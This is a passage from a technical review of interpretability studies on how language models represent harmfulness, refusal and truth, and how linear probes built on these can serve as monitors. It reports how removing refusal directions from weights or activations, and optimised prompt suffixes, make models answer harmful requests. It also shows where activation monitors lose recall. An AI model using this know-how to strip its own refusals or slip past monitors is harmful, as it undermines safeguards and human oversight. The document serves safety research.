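The largest singular direction lies almost exactly along $s$ and accounts for 95.1% of the squared length, so the set has an effective rank of 1 at a 95% threshold. Yet all 55 vectors are linearly independent, and each has a component of 0.22 along an axis on which the others have none. Raising the threshold to 99% raises the effective rank to 44.

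Effective rank, like any rank, also doesn't account for noise, so the 5% it leaves out can be the more useful part. Suppose that each harm shifts activations by 20 along its own $w_k$, and that benign activations have a standard deviation of 10 along $s$ and 1 along every private axis. The shift along $s$ is 19.5, or just under two standard deviations, and a detector on that axis catches 35% of harmful cases at 1% false positives. The shift along the private axis is 4.5, or 4.5 standard deviations, and a detector there catches 98% at the same false positive rate.

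Shah and colleagues also measured the directions of trained probes, which, as noted earlier, can differ greatly from those of the shifts themselves.

### One benign set for every category

Each of the 55 probes contrasted ten prompts from its own category with ten prompts from Alpaca, the baseline for all of them. This shared baseline can make the probes' directions similar even when the harm categories are unrelated. Suppose the average activations for Alpaca and two harm categories form an equilateral triangle. The vectors from the Alpaca average to the other two are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions. With enough dimensions, the averages for Alpaca and all 55 categories can be equally far from one another. Every pair of difference vectors then has a cosine of 0.5, even though no harm category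 is closer to another than to ordinary requests. Unrelated categories should therefore have cosines nearer 0.5 than 0.

Shah and colleagues found an overlap well above that. If the vectors were mean differences of equal length, a 95% share would mean pairwise cosines of about 0.95, and the benign average would be more than four times as far from the centre of the harm categories as the categories are. Harmfulness could explain that distance, but so could any other difference between Alpaca and the harmful dataset, such as sentence form, length or source.

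Some of the study's results point to such differences. Shah and colleagues ranked the words in a collection of toxic and ordinary text by probe score. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "precise". The researchers also clustered the probes by their weights and found that the clusters matched the dataset's broader groups of harms no better than chance. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random groupings and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.0003. So the private components may be mostly noise from using ten prompts per category, and much of the shared component may reflect style.

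Maruyama and Pace ran a similar comparison with a useful control, an untrained network. They computed mean-difference directions for seven harm categories at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random initialisation to the finished chat model, using 1,000 prompts per category and again taking all the benign prompts from Alpaca. The directions share a component but remain distinct. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence form a fairly tight cluster, privacy violations are the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination lie in between.

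Part of this arrangement was already visible before training, when the network could not represent harm. Detectors built from the untrained network also had AUROCs near 1. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary, some early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. On test sets whose benign prompts copied the structure of the harmful ones, the untrained network's detectors scored close to chance. Training reorganised the geometry, mostly in the first 100,000 steps, so the final arrangement isn't purely an artefact of the data. But neither study compared each harm category with benign prompts matched to it in topic and form, which is needed to show how much of the shared component is about harm.

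The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Directions with pairwise cosines of 0.95 count as one direction under a 95% threshold but as several when examined individually.

### From one refusal direction to refusal cones

Refusal is easier to test than harmfulness because researchers can change an activation and see whether the model still refuses. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues did this using the direction given by the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they projected it out of the residual stream at every layer and token (*ablation*), chat models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it at one layer (*steering*), the models refused harmless requests. The finding that one direction was enough to produce both effects became the standard picture of refusal.

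Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector $r$ and adjusted it by gradient descent towards three goals: the model should answer harmful prompts when $r$ is removed, refuse harmless ones when $r$ is added, and respond to harmless ones as before when $r$ is removed. They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which every combination with non-negative weights meets the same goals:

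$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

A set of this shape is called a cone. The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and measuring how often removing a direction made the model answer harmful requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions became less effective as cones gained dimensions, and this happened faster in the smaller Qwen 2.5 models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

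Perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism. Removing one in an early layer can change how strongly activations point along another in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several such directions, although each additional one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing them together worked better than removing any single one, and removing four or more together also worked better than removing the mean-difference direction. All the searches used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated by intervening on the mean-difference direction, so the searches might have missed some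 mechanisms.

The optimisation takes hours on a laptop graphics card. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, extracts a subspace in seconds. The method trains a nonlinear classifier $f$ to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, computes the gradient of its output at each of the $n$ training activations, and averages the products of each gradient with itself:

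$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

The top eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its $M$ would have rank 1. Additional directions can appear only if the classifier is nonlinear. The procedure uses $M$ to redefine the distance between activations, refits the classifier and repeats, typically six times.

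Winninger then removed one, three or five of these directions from the model's weights, giving less weight to the later ones, and measured the share of harmful requests that the model answered:

| Model | Mean difference removed | 1 direction removed | 3 removed | 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
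| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Before the intervention, Qwen3 1.7B answered 20% of the requests and the other models answered at most 2%. Removing up to ten random directions didn't change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B, so damage to the model doesn't explain the effect in those two.

Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions, but the evidence is mixed. Removing the mean-difference direction makes Qwen2.5 7B answer 65% of harmful requests but Qwen3 8B only 7%, though the two models are almost the same size. Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer and Qwen2.5 7B does not, so the difference may come from training rather than size. Removing five directions from Qwen3 14B leaves most refusals in place, so the number needed to eliminate them is unknown.

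Steering also gave a lower count than removal. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first direction induced refusals. Adding the second induced them for some prompts but soon turned the output to nonsense, and adding the remaining three had little or no effect.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed mean-difference directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Some involve hate speech or help with crimes, while others involve incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, or prompts that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B-it, directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind had cosines of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

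But ten of the eleven kinds used the same pool of benign prompts, and cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are about what the triangle argument predicts for prompt sets with nothing in common. These cosines alone can't show whether the kinds share a refusal component.

The steering experiments are more informative. At the highest steering strength, adding any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 98% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 88% of the benign ones. Joad and colleagues describe the effects as nearly identical, but this is partly because almost all the refusal rates were close to their maximum. At less than a third of that strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of benign prompts, depending on the direction. The direction also affected the wording of the replies. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that the request was unclear,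 while the general safety direction produced warnings about harm or illegality.

Removal gives better evidence of a shared component. Joad and colleagues tested it on harmful prompts that each model had originally refused:

| Model | Direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from a mixture of all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0–14% of refusals reversed | 81% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14–39% | 70% |
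| Qwen-7B-Chat | 1–74% | 87% |

A simple model with a shared axis can account for this pattern. Suppose that half of each direction's squared length lies along a common refusal axis and half along a private one. Removing the direction for one kind leaves half of the common component in place. Averaging all eleven directions cancels most of the private parts, and removing that average leaves only about 8%. So one well-chosen direction can control most refusals even when the directions measured for each kind are clearly different. (The results aren't fully consistent. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, yet in this test it reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals.)

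The researchers also looked for the common component in sparse autoencoders. For each of the eleven kinds of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished it from ordinary answers. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, were on all eleven lists, and the researchers describe these as a reusable core. But usually only a small fraction of an autoencoder's 16,384 features are active at any one token, so the lists could include many features that hardly distinguish refusals from ordinary answers, which would inflate the overlap.

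### Reading a state and controlling behaviour

A monitor needs a direction that shows whether a request is harmful, but the refusal experiments mostly find directions that control what the model does. A direction can do either without the other. For example, an activation might have three coordinates. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones, the second is 1 for every request, and the third is a copy of the first that no later layer uses. The model refuses when the first two coordinates add up to more than 1.5.

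Setting the second coordinate to 0 stops all refusals, and adding 1 to it makes the model refuse everything. It therefore passes both tests for a refusal direction, but it is useless as a detector because it has the same value for every request. The third coordinate is a perfect detector, but removing it has no effect.

Real models show something similar. When Shah and colleagues removed all 55 of their harmfulness directions from Llama, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts went from 89% to 91%. Removing only the dominant direction also gave 91%. These directions could identify harmful text in the test data with about 90% accuracy, but the model's refusals hardly depended on them. Steering along the dominant direction had more effect in Llama, where it lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for getting around refusals, from 94% to 50%. The rate in Qwen stayed at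 100%.

A five-dimensional refusal cone shows that interventions along many directions change behaviour, but some of those directions may barely vary between harmful and benign requests, so a monitor may not need five numbers. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether input text can affect one of their independent directions. They optimised suffixes, strings of text appended to harmful prompts, to reduce the activation along that direction. The suffixes reduced it, and the model answered 36% of the prompts. This makes the direction relevant to attacks but doesn't show how well it would work as a detector.

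### Recognising harm and refusing it

Harmful requests and refusals occur together in most datasets, so a direction fitted to one may actually track the other. According to Winninger's summary, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., July 2025) showed that models often encode harmfulness and refusal as distinct features, and that a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals) can suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remains.

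Suppose that, in the whitened model, harmfulness shifts activations by 3 along one axis and the intention to refuse shifts them by 4 along a perpendicular axis. A developer who compares refused harmful requests with answered benign ones would find a total shift of 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A detector using this direction would catch 99.6% of refused harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. If a jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal, the score would shift by only 1.8 and recall would drop to 30%. A detector that used only the harmfulness axis would catch 75% of harmful requests with or without the jailbreak, so it would do worse than the combined direction on ordinary test data but better on requests that get past the model's refusals.

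Joad and colleagues sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. They then compared two directions that both start from benign prompts the model answered. The first, the usual "refusal direction", leads to harmful prompts the model refused, so both harmfulness and refusal change along it. The second leads to benign prompts the model mistakenly refused, so only refusal changes. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.10, so the usual refusal direction has little in common with the direction for refusing benign requests.

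A second comparison suggests that refusal isn't a single added shift either. If it were, the change from answered to refused should point in the same direction for benign and harmful prompts, but the two directions had a cosine of only 0.28. The models refused few benign prompts, which makes the benign direction less stable, and the harmful prompts that a model answers may differ from those it refuses in topic or in how they are disguised. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with one harmfulness axis plus one refusal axis.

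When Maruyama and Pace steered Olmo's activations towards harmfulness, the model sometimes refused nearly every prompt, but steering them away from harmfulness reduced refusals only modestly from a baseline of about 31%. They interpret this asymmetry as a sign that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal.

### Truth, falsehood and neither

Truth allows cleaner comparisons, because a true sentence and a false one can differ in a single word. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, found that a direction fitted to affirmative statements fails on negated ones such as "The Sun is not a planet". They described truth with two directions. Let $t_A$ point from false to true affirmative statements, and let $t_N$ do the same for negated ones. The general truth direction and the polarity-dependent direction are then

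$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N.$$

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, reproduced this pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction $t_G$ had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. Truth and polarity span a plane, but the projection onto $t_G$ is enough to tell true statements from false ones across both forms.

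Choosing that number by size would be a mistake. The two truth directions had a cosine of −0.415. If they are equally long, 71% of their combined squared length lies along $t_P$ and 29% along $t_G$. A method that keeps the largest direction will therefore keep $t_P$, along which true affirmative statements score high and true negated ones score low. Vicidomini found that the leading direction of the differences between paired true and false sentences had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$.

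Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements that are neither true nor false as far as a model can know, using invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". For each of 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one linear probe to distinguish true statements from everything else and another to distinguish false statements from everything else. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the two probe directions would have a cosine of −1. The directions were less opposed than that, and the pair had an effective rank of 1.73 with a standard linear classifier and 1.93 with their own method, which finds the informative tokens in each sentence.

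This version of effective rank can be fractional and ranges from 1, for two vectors on the same line, to 2, for two equally long vectors at right angles, so 1.93 is close to the maximum. The result depends on the third class of statements. With only true and false statements, the task "true or not" is the same as "false or not" with the labels swapped, so the two directions would be exact opposites. If the averages for true, false and neither formed an equilateral triangle, directions computed as mean differences would have a cosine of −0.5. If "neither" lay halfway between true and false, the cosine would be −1 again. The measured values therefore suggest that statements about unknown things lie off the true–false line.

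That matters for compression, because a probe with only a true–false axis can't represent the third class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that such probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even with a procedure that allowed them to abstain. A monitor that uses one axis could also confidently misclassify a novel harm. But the invented statements contain strange words, so the third class may reflect unfamiliar text rather than claims whose truth the model can't determine.

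### Does the number depend on what the model knows?

Vicidomini proposes that the truth signal is spread over more dimensions when the model doesn't know the fact. Vicidomini's evidence is that a single axis, the leading direction of the differences between paired true and false sentences, trails a trained linear probe by more on obscure facts than on common ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the axis had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989 on common facts, a gap of 0.051. On CounterFact, a set of more obscure facts, the scores were 0.792 and 0.854, a gap of 0.062.

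But a linear probe also uses a single direction, so the gap shows only how much better the probe's direction is than the axis. The gap could widen because the obscure facts add more variation along the axis, which the probe can be trained to avoid.

The trend across models is also weaker than claimed. Vicidomini estimated each model's knowledge as the share of 200 facts it completed correctly, and reported that within each model family the gap narrows as knowledge increases. This holds for the two Llama 3.2 models. But in the Gemma 2 family, the chat version scored slightly lower than the base version (34% against 36%) and has a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). The larger Granite model scored higher than the smaller one and has a slightly larger gap, and the same is true of Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with the 0.5B version.

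When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often invite false answers, the gap grew to 0.203. Fitting one axis to varied material widened the gap far more than the model's lack of knowledge did.

The result also depended on which token was measured. Vicidomini ended each sentence with a full stop and read the activation there, so the final token was the same in true and false sentences. Without the full stop, the final token was part of the answer, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016, which made truth look almost one-dimensional.

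### The counts side by side

| Concept | What the researchers measured | Count | Model size (parameters) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, 55 categories | Directions that account for 95% of the probes' squared length | 1 in all but one layer | 8B | Shah and colleagues |
| Harmfulness, 7 categories | Cosines between mean differences | More than 1, with no exact count | 7B | Maruyama and Pace |
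| Control of refusal | Largest cone of effective directions found | Up to 5 | 1.5B–14B | Wollschläger and colleagues |
| Control of refusal | Directions removed before the model answers over half of harmful requests | 1 at 1.7B and 4B, at most 3 at 8B, more than 5 at 14B | 1.7B–14B | Winninger |
| Kinds of refusal | Cosines between mean differences | 11 distinct directions in two clusters | 9B | Joad and colleagues |
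| Truth and polarity | Directions for affirmative and negated statements | 2 | 1.5B | Vicidomini, after Bürger and colleagues |
| "True" and "false" | Fractional effective rank of two probes | 1.73–1.93 | 3B–14B | Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad |

These numbers have different upper limits. Shah and colleagues could have found at most 55 directions, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad at most two. A 95% threshold would also count two probe directions of equal length as one whenever their cosine was above 0.9 or below −0.9. Joad and colleagues found eleven directions because they defined eleven kinds of refusal, and finer categories would have given more. The count of five for refusal cones depends on how well the search worked and how weak a direction can be and still count.

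The table also cannot show whether dimension grows with model size, because both the model and the method change from row to row. Winninger, and separately Wollschläger and colleagues, compared model sizes using a fixed method, but both comparisons concern control of refusal.

The seven counts don't measure how few coordinates a detector needs. Measuring that requires discarding the other coordinates and retesting the detector.

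## Keeping only a few dimensions, or removing them, and testing again

Researchers can keep a few dimensions, discard the rest and check whether a detector still works, or they can remove a few dimensions and fit a new detector to what remains. The first test shows whether the few dimensions are enough for the data at hand, and the second shows whether the new detector finds anything usable elsewhere. Success in the first test does not imply failure in the second, or vice versa, because a signal copied into a hundred coordinates survives both. Most of these experiments use test data similar to the training data, which is the easiest case for compression.

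### Ten components and a full stop

The most striking result for variance-ranked compression comes from Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, published in March. The method needs no harmful examples. It takes the last-token activations of 200 ordinary Alpaca prompts, finds their leading principal component $c$, and computes the angle between $c$ and each new activation $x$:

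$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert}\right).$$

A prompt's score depends on how many standard deviations its angle lies from the safe average, in either direction. In six versions of two small Qwen models, the AUROC for separating AdvBench from Alpaca ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. The AUROC for separating AdvBench from XSTest, whose benign prompts look harmful, was 1.000 in all six.

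Llorente-Saguer then used angles to two principal components, ranking the dimensions by their variance over the safe prompts and varying how many were used to compute the angles. Keeping the top ten, about 1% of the total, gave the best AUROC in all six models, and AUROC fell steadily as more were added. If this held generally, a monitor could discard 99% of the dimensions without using any labels and detect harm better.

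But the angles of the harmful prompts varied much less than those of the safe prompts, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 radians compared with 0.18 to 0.27. Llorente-Saguer suspected that this was because AdvBench prompts share a sentence template. A shared final character would also make the angles similar, because the method uses only the last token. The final punctuation that distinguishes AdvBench from Alpaca is also missing from every XSTest prompt. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation in a study of 12 models published in April, but the March paper doesn't mention doing so.

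On the stripped prompts, a similar label-free angle had an average AUROC of only 0.61, and its recall at 1% false positives was never above 0.012. Projecting onto a random direction gave an average AUROC of 0.64. (In both cases Llorente-Saguer chose after the test whether high or low scores should count as harmful, which can only help.)

The April study also measures the angle from the average safe activation instead of the leading component, max-pools over all tokens instead of using the last one, and adds harder test sets. The reference direction and the test sets can't explain the drop. In the March study, the angle from the safe average gave AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95 for AdvBench against Alpaca. In the April study, the same comparison in the same two model families gave 0.55 to 0.64. The most likely causes are therefore punctuation and pooling, and testing the last-token angle on stripped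 prompts would separate their effects. Until someone runs that test, the ten-component result is weak evidence that harm is represented in the largest components.

The March detector would also have made a poor monitor, despite an AUROC of 0.964 on the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Safe angles in that model averaged 1.161 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.272. If they follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 0.70 radians from their average. Harmful prompts lay 0.65 radians from that average on average, with a standard deviation of 0.034, so the threshold would catch only about 7% of them.

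### When the largest components do hold the signal

Variance-ranked compression does better when the behaviour to be detected is common and stereotyped. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, many about events after its training data ended. The model answered 402 wrongly and declined to answer 147. Kazei tried to predict whether the model would answer wrongly or decline, using the activation of the last prompt token, before the model generated any text.

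A linear probe on the top two of 2,048 principal components was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong answer". Kazei's standard probe uses 16 components and reached an AUROC of 0.944. It was 7.4 points more accurate than a classifier that used only the words of the question, so it wasn't relying only on the topic. When Kazei varied the number of components from 4 to 64, the best accuracy stayed within five points for every label tested. A five-point difference still matters, since the two-component probe beats guessing by only 13.7 points.

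The variance formula $p(1-p)m^2$ helps explain why so few components are enough. Refusals make up 19% of replies, so for the same shift $m$ they add more than a hundred times as much variance as a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand cases. Nearly all of them begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so they also form a tight cluster. These are refusals for lack of knowledge, and a rare harmful behaviour would be neither as frequent nor as tightly clustered.

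The top 16 components kept enough information to predict a common behaviour but missed most of a direction that can cause it. Kazei found a sparse autoencoder feature that triggers the opening words of a refusal. Adding its direction to the activation made the model begin with refusal words on all 30 test questions that it had previously answered wrongly. The feature's cosine with the closest direction in the 16-component subspace was at most 0.37, so the subspace held no more than 14% of the feature's squared length. Covering half of the feature took about 60 components.

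### Two to eight components chosen with labels

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a similar sweep with label-guided compression. They gave 11 models correct and incorrect answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and recorded the last-token activations. They then used *partial least squares*, a method that finds the directions along which activations vary most closely with the label, and trained a linear probe on the top 1 to 32 of these. The table shows AUROCs for five of the models:

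| Model | 1 component | Best number of components | 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.718 | 0.758 with 3 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.873 with 8 | 0.810 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.902 with 5 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 with 2 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 with 2 | 0.939 |

All 11 models did best with between two and eight components. This sweep measures how many components a linear probe needs to build a good single direction, so it doesn't imply that correctness occupies a subspace of two to eight dimensions, as Cho and colleagues conclude. A linear probe trained on eight components still combines them into one score, which is a projection onto a single direction. With a yes/no label, the first component is the mean-difference direction after rescaling each coordinate, and the later ones let the probe tilt away from noisy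 directions.

The 32 components include the best three or five, so they contain at least as much information. The probe does worse with 32 because it has more weights to estimate from the same few hundred questions. In GPT-2, the standard deviation across test folds rose from 0.003 with one component to 0.034 with 32, which fits this explanation.

The best number of components also varies between datasets and runs. When Cho and colleagues repeated the sweep on Qwen2-7B with four datasets, it ranged from 2 to 12. For TruthfulQA, it was 12 in this run and 5 in the main one, but the curve is so flat that the results for 8 and 12 components differed by only 0.005.

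Compression hardly reduced detection performance. Cho and colleagues compared a full-width linear probe in nine models with a simpler rule that keeps eight components and assigns each example to the class with the closer average. The simpler rule's AUROC ranged from 0.003 below the probe's to 0.030 above it. Labels were essential, however, and detectors built from label-free features of the same activations reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62.

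### One direction, and the recall that AUROC hides

For harmful requests on familiar data, a single well-chosen direction is enough to get a high AUROC. In the April study, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and tested them on 670 harmful and 750 benign ones, some of which came from other datasets. One direction was the mean difference. Another started from the mean difference and moved by gradient ascent to increase

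$$\hat U(w) = \frac{1}{n_H n_B}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{j \in B} \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big),$$

where $H$ and $B$ are the harmful and benign prompts and $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. This is a smoothed AUROC, since each term is close to 1 when a harmful prompt clearly outscores a benign one. The two directions ended up only 9 degrees apart on average, but their recall differed noticeably:

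| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall expected from bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.74 |
| Mean-difference direction | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0.67 |
| Angle from a direction fitted with labels | 0.962 | 0.607 | 0.57 |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.89 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.44 |

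The top three rows are averages over the 12 models. The bottom three are guard models, separate language models trained to recognise unsafe text.

AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so everything that happens below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to it. If benign and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, then

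$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(\delta/\sqrt{2}\big), \qquad R = \Phi(\delta - 2.33).$$

The table's last column uses these formulas. Even with perfectly regular scores, an AUROC gap of 0.007 near the top of the scale corresponds to a recall gap of about 0.07.

ShieldGemma does much worse than its AUROC would suggest because it gives certain benign prompts high scores. Its recall was 0.80 to 0.95 when Alpaca was the only benign data, depending on the source of the harmful prompts, but only 0.15 to 0.31 when XSTest was used instead. A recall figure therefore means little without a description of the benign data.

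Recall is also harder to measure, because the 1% threshold depends on only the seven or eight highest scores among 750 benign prompts. For the mean difference in the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the 95% confidence interval for recall ran from 0.50 to 0.76. The optimised direction's advantage is more convincing than any one interval suggests, because its recall matched or exceeded that of the mean difference in all 12 models.

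Further training can make a fixed direction miss many more positive cases than the drop in AUROC suggests. When Llorente-Saguer applied the mean-difference direction from the base Gemma-3 model to its chat version, AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, but recall fell from 0.751 to 0.175. Fitting a new direction to the chat version restored both. In the other three model families, AUROC fell by at most 0.010.

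Keeping only the leading principal component of benign activations would preserve about 2% of the harm direction's squared length, because the harm direction, measured as the mean difference, lies about 82 degrees from that component. This is about twenty times what a random direction would hold in a thousand dimensions, but the component's average AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.665 compared with 0.64 for random directions. Llorente-Saguer doesn't report how much the next nine components hold, so the April data neither confirm nor refute the ten-component result from March.

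Labels mattered more than the number of dimensions. The label-free angle detector and the angle detector in the table both produce one number per prompt, and both start from the average safe activation as a reference. The label-free detector has an average AUROC of 0.61. The detector in the table uses labels to adjust the reference, which turned it by about 21 degrees on average and raised the AUROC to 0.962.

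The scoring formula matters too. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, the AUROC of plain projections fell below 0.80, while the fitted angle stayed above 0.95. An angle ignores the length of the activation, so irrelevant differences in length may explain the projections' lower AUROC.

### One number per layer

A detector can also keep one number from each layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, fit a covariance-corrected direction at every layer and record its cosine similarity with the last token's activation. For a model with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, this leaves 32 numbers instead of 131,072. The cosines tend to rise steadily across layers for harmful prompts and to stay flat or fluctuate for benign ones. Their detector, HERALD, summarises the sequence in seven features, such as its final value, its total rise and the first layer where it passes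 a threshold, and feeds them to a very small neural network.

The evaluation uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall, averaged over the harmful and benign classes. In OLMo2-7B, the average over eight test sets was:

| What the detector uses | F1 |
|---|---|
| Seven features from all layers | 89.3 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 88.5 |
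| Last layer's number alone | 87.8 |
| Seven features from random directions | 79.9 |

The other 31 numbers therefore add 1.5 points to what the last layer provides. The gain was larger on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, where F1 rose from 96.3 to 98.4. Mohammad and Bayazıt argue that the intent of such prompts emerges gradually, which makes the path through the layers informative. HERALD did worse on vaguer harms, trailing the best guard model by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and by 8.4 on OpenAI's moderation set. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest adding several directions per layer for such cases. Like AUROC, F1 at one threshold doesn't show how many harms the detector would catch at 1% false positives.

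In Llama-3.1-8B, HERALD with random directions scored 77.2, close to the 79.0 of a linear classifier trained on the model's input embeddings. That is surprisingly high, because in the whitened model a random direction in 4,096 dimensions keeps almost none of a shift. But real activations vary mostly along a few directions, and harmful and benign prompts in public datasets often differ in length and style as well as in harmfulness. Almost any projection can pick up some of these differences. A compressed detector's score is therefore easier to interpret alongside the score of a random projection of the same size.

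### Removing everything a linear probe can use

The opposite experiment is to remove directions and test whether a new probe can still find the label. According to the theorem in *LEACE*, linear probes cannot find it if and only if the class averages are equal.

A linear probe can achieve a lower log loss than a constant score exactly when the harmful and benign activations have different averages. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score at the class average, so if the averages are equal, both classes have the same average score. Log loss, the usual training objective, is convex in the score, so the average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score. The probe therefore does no better than one that gives every input that same score. If the averages differ, a probe with a small weight along the difference has a lower log loss than any constant.

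*LEACE* also derives the removal that changes the activations least. With a yes/no label, where removing the mean difference is enough, it becomes

$$x' = x - \frac{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the class averages, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of all the data. The fraction measures how far the activation lies along the covariance-corrected direction, and the formula then subtracts that multiple of the mean difference. In a test on short biographies, this removed a linear probe's ability to tell women from men in the activations of BERT, an older language model. A probe that predicted the person's profession still had an accuracy of 77.3%, down from 79.3%.

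*Iterative nullspace projection*, the older method of repeatedly removing a probe's direction and refitting the probe, gives much higher counts. A good probe's direction usually differs from the mean difference, so the averages still differ after removing it.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, noise has a standard deviation of 10 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, and harm shifts activations by (5, 3). The best probe uses almost only the second coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves the noisy first coordinate, where a new probe still reaches 0.64, so a second round is necessary. Projecting out the mean difference instead would have reduced the AUROC to 0.5 in one round.

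The gap grows with the number of noise levels. Suppose harm shifts thirty coordinates, and each has independent noise of a different size. Nullspace projection then has to remove thirty directions, deleting all thirty coordinates, before the class averages are equal. Removing the mean difference still takes one step, and the best possible detector is still a single weighted sum of the coordinates.

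*LEACE* compares two methods for removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations. With 18 classes, making the class averages equal requires removing at most 17 dimensions, and the closed-form method removed exactly 17. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a new probe still predicted parts of speech better than always guessing the most common class.

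Cho and colleagues saw a similar contrast for correctness. In five models, a single projection, learned by training an eraser against a probe, lowered the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51. Nullspace projection lowered it gradually, with the largest drop after the first removal. They point out that neither result sets a limit on how many dimensions the model uses, because one removal would be enough to erase a yes/no label even if the model used eight.

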